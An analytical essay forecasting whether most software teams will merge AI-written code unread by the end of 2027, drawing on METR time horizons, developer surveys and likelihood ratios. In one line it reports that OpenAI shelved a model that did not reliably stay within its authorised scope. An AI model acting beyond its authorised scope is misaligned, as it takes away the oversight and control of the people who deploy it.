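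The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December requires a doubling about every seven months. But the median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon at 80% until 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. The 2030 date would mean that each later doubling takes at least two and a half years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have extrapolated a trend for the first question and picked a date that felt sensible for the second.

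A precise number can mislead when people report it without the question forecasters were asked. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's early results was that the average expert thought 23% of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute's report first presented the 23% as the probability of the scenario itself. After readers objected, the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

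### Numbers compared with "soon"

Company leaders and survey respondents mostly answered different questions, so their scores can't be compared directly, but the direction of their errors can. Outcomes should exceed a good forecaster's medians about half of the time. In the AI 2025 survey, outcomes exceeded the median forecast on five of the six measures in the table, twice by a tiny margin. Even if the medians were perfect, outcomes would exceed at least five of the six about 11% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that respondents' forecasts were too low.

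The "very soon" claims were more one-sided. None of the six that are settled on strict readings came true by the deadline. If the speakers meant that each claim had a 50% chance of coming true by its deadline, and were right about those odds, all six would fail 1.6% of the time. This calculation, like the earlier one, treats the outcomes as independent, which they aren't. These results suggest that people who state numbers have been less biased than people who say "soon".

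But much of the difference comes from the questions. The SWE-bench question fixed the set of problems, the number of attempts and the date, so nobody could argue about the answer. Six of seven "very soon" claims came true on lenient readings, whereas a score of 80.9% can't be read leniently or strictly. Forecasters can also extrapolate from past benchmark scores, but they have no similar record for a claim about replacing a mid-level engineer. Forecasts with numbers can still be too optimistic. *AI 2027* gave far more numbers than any executive's claim, and its lateness ratio of about 1.5 for 2025 is at the low end of the range for Amodei's 90% prediction.

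### Benchmarks, usefulness and reliability

Forecasts of usefulness were too low for revenue and too high for research speedup. Revenue grew about twice as much as the AI 2025 respondents expected, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. But the AI Futures Project found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted. It had since decided that its original estimate of the speedup at the scenario's start was too high, so its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as that original figure. Customers can pay for a tool long before anyone can show how much time it saves, and revenue is weak evidence of how often someone has to correct the result.

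Reliability forecasts are much rarer. One of Steinhardt's original four benchmarks came close to testing reliability, though not in coding. It measured how well a system recognises images that someone has altered slightly to fool it. Forecasters expected 70.4% by June 2022, and the best system scored 66.6%. It was the only one of the four on which AI did worse than they expected. A gap of about four points on one image test is thin evidence, but it fits the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that accuracy has risen faster than reliability.

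*AI 2027* predicted that the agents of mid-2025 would be impressive in theory but "in practice unreliable". The AI Futures Project graded this as broadly accurate and added that coding agents might have been slightly more reliable than it expected. The scenario gives numbers for computing power, revenue and benchmark scores, but it describes reliability only in words. Its creators therefore can't calculate a pace of progress for reliability, and a critic could dispute the grade just as people dispute Amodei's.

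The Forecasting Research Institute's question about 80% horizons is the closest to a numerical forecast of how dependably AI can code. It uses a higher success rate than the usual 50%, but it doesn't measure whether the same agent would succeed again on the same task. Opus 4.6, for example, solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least once, but only four on all six attempts. Cotra's January forecast concerned the 50% horizon, so it couldn't have captured this inconsistency. In her August review, she cited poor reliability and judgement as a reason agents still couldn't organise a wedding.

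Forecasts about bug-free code, including Mantic's market and Gary Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, don't resolve until 2027 or later. In a review that language models drafted and people checked, Sarma and colleagues complain that forecasting of human-level AI "lacks resolved forecasts for calibration". The same is true of forecasting reliable code. Nobody seems to have forecast, a year ahead, how many AI-written changes maintainers would merge, how often a company would revert its changes, or how often an agent would succeed on every attempt. Nor does anybody seem to have forecast the rate of serious defects in code that no person has read.

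## Forecasting from the next claim

In *We are all Product Engineers now* (September 2026), Voss wrote that the death of code review "hasn't happened yet, but it looks like it's about to". Voss didn't say when it would happen or whose review would end. A reader can still turn the claim into a forecast by asking why similar claims were premature, how far agents are from being reliable enough, and how quickly companies would respond.

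### Why earlier claims came too early

Speakers often support a claim about reliability with a number that measures something else. Voss expects agents to take over review and maintenance partly because scores on bug-fixing benchmarks rose from roughly 50% to 95% in two years. But METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed such tests. The benchmarks also describe each bug to the agent, so they don't test whether it can notice bugs that nobody has reported. In its November 2026 update, METR tried models on work that is harder to check, including designing new evaluations of AI systems. Its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

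A weak measure can still point in the right direction, though. The best models now score about 59% on the harder benchmarks that Voss cites, close to what the best models scored on the easier ones two years ago. Greptile's *Lessons Learned About Coding Agents from Millions of AI-Generated PR's* (2026) suggests, from early data on reverts and rewritten code, that agents may already compete with people in serious projects. Greptile isn't a neutral source, because it sells an AI code reviewer.

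A second cause is treating one leading company as typical of the whole industry. Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), developers at more than 500 organisations put the figure near 30% for the first quarter of that year. But other companies can catch up fast. DX titled its next quarterly survey *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*. In another survey, described by Inc. Russia, the share of developers who wrote at least half of their code with AI rose from 12% to 42% in a year. A leading company is a better guide to what the rest of the industry will do in a year or two than to what it does now.

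Listeners may also mistake a 50% success rate for near-certainty. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline figures normally refer to 50% success, so the model may well fail at half of such tasks. Careful forecasters allow for this. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) bases its forecast of when AI could replace a leading AI company's software engineers on the 80% horizon, the length of tasks that AI can complete with 80% success. One of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks this horizon would have to reach one year, down from his earlier estimate of three.

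Many speakers also profit if people believe them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR examined its data. Companies that sell tools for checking code have the opposite interest. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and managers that found widespread trouble with review (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A commercial interest is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't make a claim false.

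Finally, organisations take time to change how they review code. In the survey Kerner describes, 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. According to daily.dev (2026), the models had improved a lot, but AI's share of merged code rose slowly in early 2026 because teams hadn't yet adapted how they worked.

Review can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Using data from 22,000 developers, Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* found that 31% more pull requests merged without any review as teams went from low to high AI use. The evidence from public projects is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes.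 In another sample, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) found no human reviewer on 44% of merged agent-written changes in May and June, and on 55% in July and August. Each period's sample had fewer than 300 changes, and the mix of agents may have changed between them.

Voss's claim seems most vulnerable to the first and last of these problems, because it relies on benchmarks and would come true only if thousands of companies changed their habits.

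### What insiders know

People inside AI companies see models months before the public does. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to results from unreleased models. According to Infobae, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at nearly twice their earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure on Anthropic's own index was 1.9. An earlier company document had given 1.7, and METR said its own number was higher because it included unreleased models.

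Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this should have surprised nobody, because insiders had been saying so for months. Ryan Greenblatt, a careful outsider, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In this case, people who gave extra weight to what insiders said made better predictions than people who relied on public evidence.

But insiders can also misjudge what they see. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence. Staff also told METR that AI still mainly assisted with research rather than working fully autonomously. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

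An insider's advantage also depends on the question. Seeing unreleased models helps insiders a lot in predicting what agents will be able to do next spring, but very little in predicting when a bank will change its review policy. The AI Futures Project gives insiders' claims some weight because if nobody at the AI companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be good evidence against it, so the fact that some of them do expect it is some evidence for it.

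### Fixing the question

The forecast below, made at the end of November 2026, is about whether most professional teams using coding agents will, by 31 December 2027, merge agent-written changes to production code without a human reading them.

The wording needs tightening because, if a single unread change is enough, the answer may already be yes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 32% of all changes got no human review in April 2026. So a team counts only if, in the last three months of 2027, it merges more than half of its agent-written changes to production code without anyone reading them first. Skimming the code counts as reading it, but looking only at the test results doesn't.

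Studies of pull requests usually record only reviewers, but the person who gave the agent its task also counts as a reader. Agarwal and colleagues found that the developer who had invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40% of agent-written changes. In a Linux Foundation survey, six in ten contributors said they went through AI-generated code line by line before submitting it, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (2026). The share that nobody read is therefore probably well below the 55% that Amplifying found had no human reviewer.

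A later survey with the same question as Kerner's could settle the forecast. The answer would be yes if fewer than half of respondents whose teams use agents said people still reviewed most or all AI-generated code. If nobody repeats the survey, a similar one with at least 300 respondents would do.

The deadline is 13 months away, so this is a "very soon" claim. The forecast starts from the base rate for such claims on strict readings, which is 12.5%.

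### From doublings to dates

To be right 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, a model needs a 50% time horizon much longer than those tasks. *Choosing a standard of reliability* gives two estimates of how much longer: 69 times if the chance of failure is constant, and about 2,600 times on the logistic curve fitted to Claude Opus 4.5. If *L* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's current 50% horizon and *k* is 69 or 2,600, the number of doublings still needed is:

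n = log₂(k × L / h)

The wait is n times the doubling time. METR measured a doubling time of 89 days (about 2.9 months) in January 2026, and several later estimates were about four months. Faisal gives 3.6 months in METR's November update.

The count of doublings starts from GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours, or one working week. For week-long tasks, *L* equals *h*, so the full 6.1 to 11.3 doublings remain. Most changes are much smaller. For a change that would take a person an hour, Astra's horizon is already 40 times the task's length, so only 0.8 to 6 doublings remain.

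That starting point comes from tasks that METR can score, and real work is harder. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, halved METR's horizons to estimate how models would do on engineering tasks inside an AI company, which adds one doubling. METR's own comparison suggests a larger gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about six times as long when measured by the tests as when measured by the maintainers' decisions. The last row of the table adds that difference, which is 2.6 doublings.

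| Tasks the model must get right 99% of the time | Doublings needed | Wait at four months each | Wait at 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week-long tasks | 6.1 to 11.3 | 24 to 45 months | 18 to 33 months |
| One-hour tasks | 0.8 to 6.0 | 3 to 24 months | 2 to 18 months |
| One-hour tasks, judged by maintainers | 3.4 to 8.7 | 14 to 35 months | 10 to 25 months |

On the first row, no agent would be reliable enough before spring 2028, while on the second, one could be in early 2027. The choice of task length therefore affects the date more than the choice of doubling time, so anyone who quotes "6 to 11 doublings" should say which tasks they mean.

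The longer waits are probably too pessimistic. They depend on a curve that METR later found too shallow, and counting from Astra's release in September would shorten every wait by almost three months. But the shorter waits could be too optimistic. Naam found that horizons in real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. If the true doubling time there were eight months, the waits in the third column would all double. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

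### What automated review could change

An agent doesn't have to be right 99% of the time if another system catches most of its mistakes. Suppose a team can accept one bad change in 100. If automated reviewers catch 82% of bad changes, the agent can be wrong 5.6% of the time, because the 18% they miss would be about 1% of all changes. At a doubling time of four months, the agent would be reliable enough 10 to 17 months sooner. If the reviewers catch only 44%, the agent can be wrong 1.8% of the time, and it would be reliable enough three to six months sooner.

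Both catch rates come from a benchmark that Osmani cites in *Agentic Code Review* (2026) for two commercial tools, Greptile and CodeRabbit. He also describes an engineer who ran four AI reviewers on 146 pull requests. They flagged 617 places in the code, 93% of which were each flagged by only one reviewer. A team could therefore catch more by running several tools, though some of those flags were presumably false alarms.

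With an 82% catch rate, the wait in the table's last row falls from 14–35 months to 4–17 months. The deadline is within the new range, so the forecast depends heavily on how good automated review is.

There are reasons to doubt the 82%. Osmani warns that models from the same family tend to miss the same mistakes, and that a model reviewing code rarely notices a requirement nobody wrote down. The password leak on the shop's login page is that kind of mistake. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that only 45% of pull requests reviewed solely by AI were merged, compared with 68% of those reviewed solely by people. Much of the AI reviewers' feedback on the rejected ones was useless. The two groups of pull requests may have differed in other ways, but few teams will stop reading code themselves if their AI reviewer makes so many useless comments.

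### How long teams would take to respond

Even a reliable agent won't end review at once. For the answer to be yes, the 82% in Kerner's survey has to fall by more than 32 points in 13 months. There are two rough guides to how fast such habits change:

- The share of developers who wrote at least half of their code with AI rose 30 points in a year. At that pace, the 82% would fall to about 50% by the deadline.
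- Use of AI review tools rose from 17% to 28% in a year, according to LeadDev, which ran the survey Kerner describes. At that pace, the 82% would fall to about 70%.

The second change is closer to the question than the first, in which developers adopted something that saved them effort. Dropping human review also requires someone to accept the blame if it goes wrong. A lag of six to 18 months after agents become reliable enough seems reasonable, though it is a guess.

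Reading AI-written code may already be less common than the 82% in Kerner's survey suggests. In a survey by TestMu AI, *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026), only 55% of teams said they relied on manual review of AI-written code. 51% handed the code to testing staff, who may not read it, and some teams did both. TestMu AI sells testing tools. It also asked a different question from Kerner's survey, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

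### Updating the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one outcome over another. It is the chance of seeing that evidence if the prediction will come true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the prediction will fail. Multiplying the old odds that the prediction will come true by this ratio gives the new odds.

Reliability is still in doubt, and 82% of respondents report that people review most or all AI code. This evidence would be surprising if most teams were going to stop reading AI code within 13 months. Its probability might be 30% if the prediction is going to come true and 75% if it is going to fail, a ratio of 0.4. The signs that unreviewed merging is rising favour the prediction. They might be 60% likely if it is going to come true and 40% likely otherwise, a ratio of 1.5.

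A single likelihood ratio should reflect both the speaker's knowledge and their interest. Suppose the head of an AI company says that review will end by December 2027. Because they have a product to sell, they might say so 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false, a ratio of 1.3. A disinterested insider who would say it 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false would have a ratio of 2. The commercial interest moves the ratio towards 1, at which a listener learns nothing from the statement, but it doesn't make the statement evidence against the claim.

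| Step | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for "very soon" claims, strict readings | | 1 to 7 | 12.5% |
| Reliability still in doubt, and most AI code still read | 0.4 | 1 to 17.5 | 5.4% |
| Signs that unreviewed merging is rising | 1.5 | 1 to 11.7 | 7.9% |
| The head of an AI company makes the claim | 1.3 | 1 to 9 | 10% |

The ratio for the speaker has to be small because the base rate already comes largely from claims by AI companies and their leaders. For Voss, who works in AI evaluation and describes no unreleased models, a ratio of 1 is fair, which leaves the forecast at about 8%.

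A separate calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that agents and automated reviewers together are reliable enough for ordinary changes by mid-2027, and a 15% chance that most teams would then stop reading by December. If the systems aren't reliable enough, there is perhaps a 5% chance that overloaded teams stop reading anyway. The total is 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 5%, or 9%.

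The final forecast for a claim by the head of an AI company is 10%, with a range of 4% to 28%. Of the assumptions, the base rate affects the forecast most. A base rate of 5% gives 4%, and a base rate of one in three, estimated from the single earlier claim about the end of review, gives 28%. The ratio of 0.4 has the next largest effect. Someone who thinks automated review will soon make up for agents' mistakes might use 1 instead, which would raise the forecast to 22%. The definition matters more than either assumption. If teams only had to leave some of their agent-written changes unread, 85% would be a reasonable forecast.

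### The same question for one laboratory

A narrower claim is that, by the same date, Anthropic will merge most of its agent-written production changes unread. The strict base rate is too low for this claim, because several of the earlier claims failed only when applied to the whole industry. The lenient rate of 78% is too high, because it also counts claims as correct under lower standards of reliability. The geometric mean of the two odds is √(1/7 × 7/2) = 0.71, which is a probability of 41%.

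Some of the evidence supports a higher estimate. According to company figures in Osmani's article, only 16% of Anthropic's pull requests got a substantive review before it introduced its own AI reviewer, and 54% did afterwards. People may have read many of the others and approved them without comment, but the company evidently did not routinely examine every change closely.

Staff at leading laboratories also produce more code than anyone can comfortably read. Epoch AI examined 7,524 pull requests in the public code of OpenAI's agent, Codex. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Together, these findings might justify a ratio of 1.5.

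A laboratory also has unusual reasons for caution. OpenAI has already shelved a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, which suggests a ratio of 0.7. An Anthropic executive who made the prediction would know the company's plans and could help make it come true, so a ratio of 1.5 is fair, even allowing for the commercial interest.

The resulting odds are 0.71 × 1.5 × 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.1, a probability of about 53%. Starting from 25% instead of 41% gives 34%, and starting from 60% gives 70%. Narrowing the claim from most teams to one laboratory makes it about five times as likely, which is a good reason to ask first whose code the claim covers.

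### The cost of each mistake

A forecast of 10% doesn't tell a team what to do. For that, the team needs the chance that agents are reliable enough for its own changes, and the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let *F* be the loss from dropping review when the code isn't ready, and *M* the loss from continuing to review code that no longer needs it. Dropping review is worthwhile only if the chance that the code is ready is greater than:

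F / (F + M)

Suppose two invented teams are deciding when to stop reading the code an AI system writes. A payments company would lose $180,000 a month from faults if it stopped too soon and waste $20,000 a month if it kept reading unnecessarily, so it should be more than 90% sure the system is reliable before it stops. A team that maintains an internal dashboard would lose $500 a month if it stopped too soon and waste $2,000 a month if it kept reading unnecessarily, so it needs to be only 20% sure.

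Faros offers some evidence of what happens when quality declines. As teams went from low to high AI use, bugs per developer rose 54% and incidents per pull request more than tripled. Teams with strong engineering practices did no better. But the data show only a correlation, and many things besides review changed at these companies. Faros also sells software for measuring engineering work.

Some of the harm takes longer to appear. *Should humans still review all your code?* (Holkeri, 2026) cites a study of 807 GitHub projects in which adopting the AI code editor Cursor made the code about 41% more complex by one measure. A team that lets complex code build up unread is betting that future models can untangle it. If they can't, the team may find it hard to go back to reviewing the code, because nobody understands it.

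Ignoring a "soon" that proves true usually does less harm than trusting one that proves false, and the loss stops when the team changes its mind. The same teams in Faros's data finished 66% more large features per developer, though most of their changes apparently still got some review. So a team can get much of the benefit of coding agents while still reviewing the changes. A team loses more by waiting if reviewers are its bottleneck, as 45% of respondents in Kerner's survey said they were.

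For someone working alone, the benefits of no longer reading the code can outweigh the risks. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading them. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and runs an automated check before each merge. No large team or old system depends on his code, so he risks much less than a bank would by doing the same.

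Most teams can make different decisions for different kinds of code. CodeRabbit merges most of its low-risk changes without human review, its chief executive told Kerner, but engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose that freedom until their record improves. A team that wants to try this can first let the agents and automated reviewers approve one kind of change while people keep reading those changes. If about 300 in a row contain no serious fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes do. At ten changes per working day, that takes six weeks.

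### What should change the forecast

It helps to list these observations in advance, as Greenblatt did for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI. He wrote in 2025 that he would raise his estimate of the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from about 6% to perhaps 15% if, by June 2026, AI were making research engineers three times as fast and usually finishing tasks of several weeks.

An observation is useful only if it would be surprising. In a small survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold by 2029. Their median estimate rose from 8% to 18% if they assumed that AI would outperform researchers on month-long open-ended projects. Better-than-human scores on a benchmark of day-long tasks would have changed their estimates little, since many already expected such scores.

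For the forecast about most professional teams:

- **Raise it to about 30%** if a survey in mid-2027 finds that fewer than 65% of respondents say people still review most or all AI code.
- **Raise it** if several large companies publish six months of data showing that unread changes cause no more serious defects than similar changes that people read. Only 22% of respondents in Kerner's survey said their organisations tracked defects that reached users.
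- **Raise it** if maintainers of mature projects accept 95% of agents' changes at the first attempt.
- **Lower it** if auditors or insurers begin to require a human reader. Holkeri notes that SOC 2, a widely used security standard, requires companies to control, test and approve changes but doesn't say that a person must read them.
- **Lower it** if investigators trace a very costly failure to code that nobody had read, and other companies tighten their rules in response.
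- **Leave it alone** if a model tops another bug-fixing benchmark, AI's share of the code rises again, or one more executive says "soon" without new evidence.
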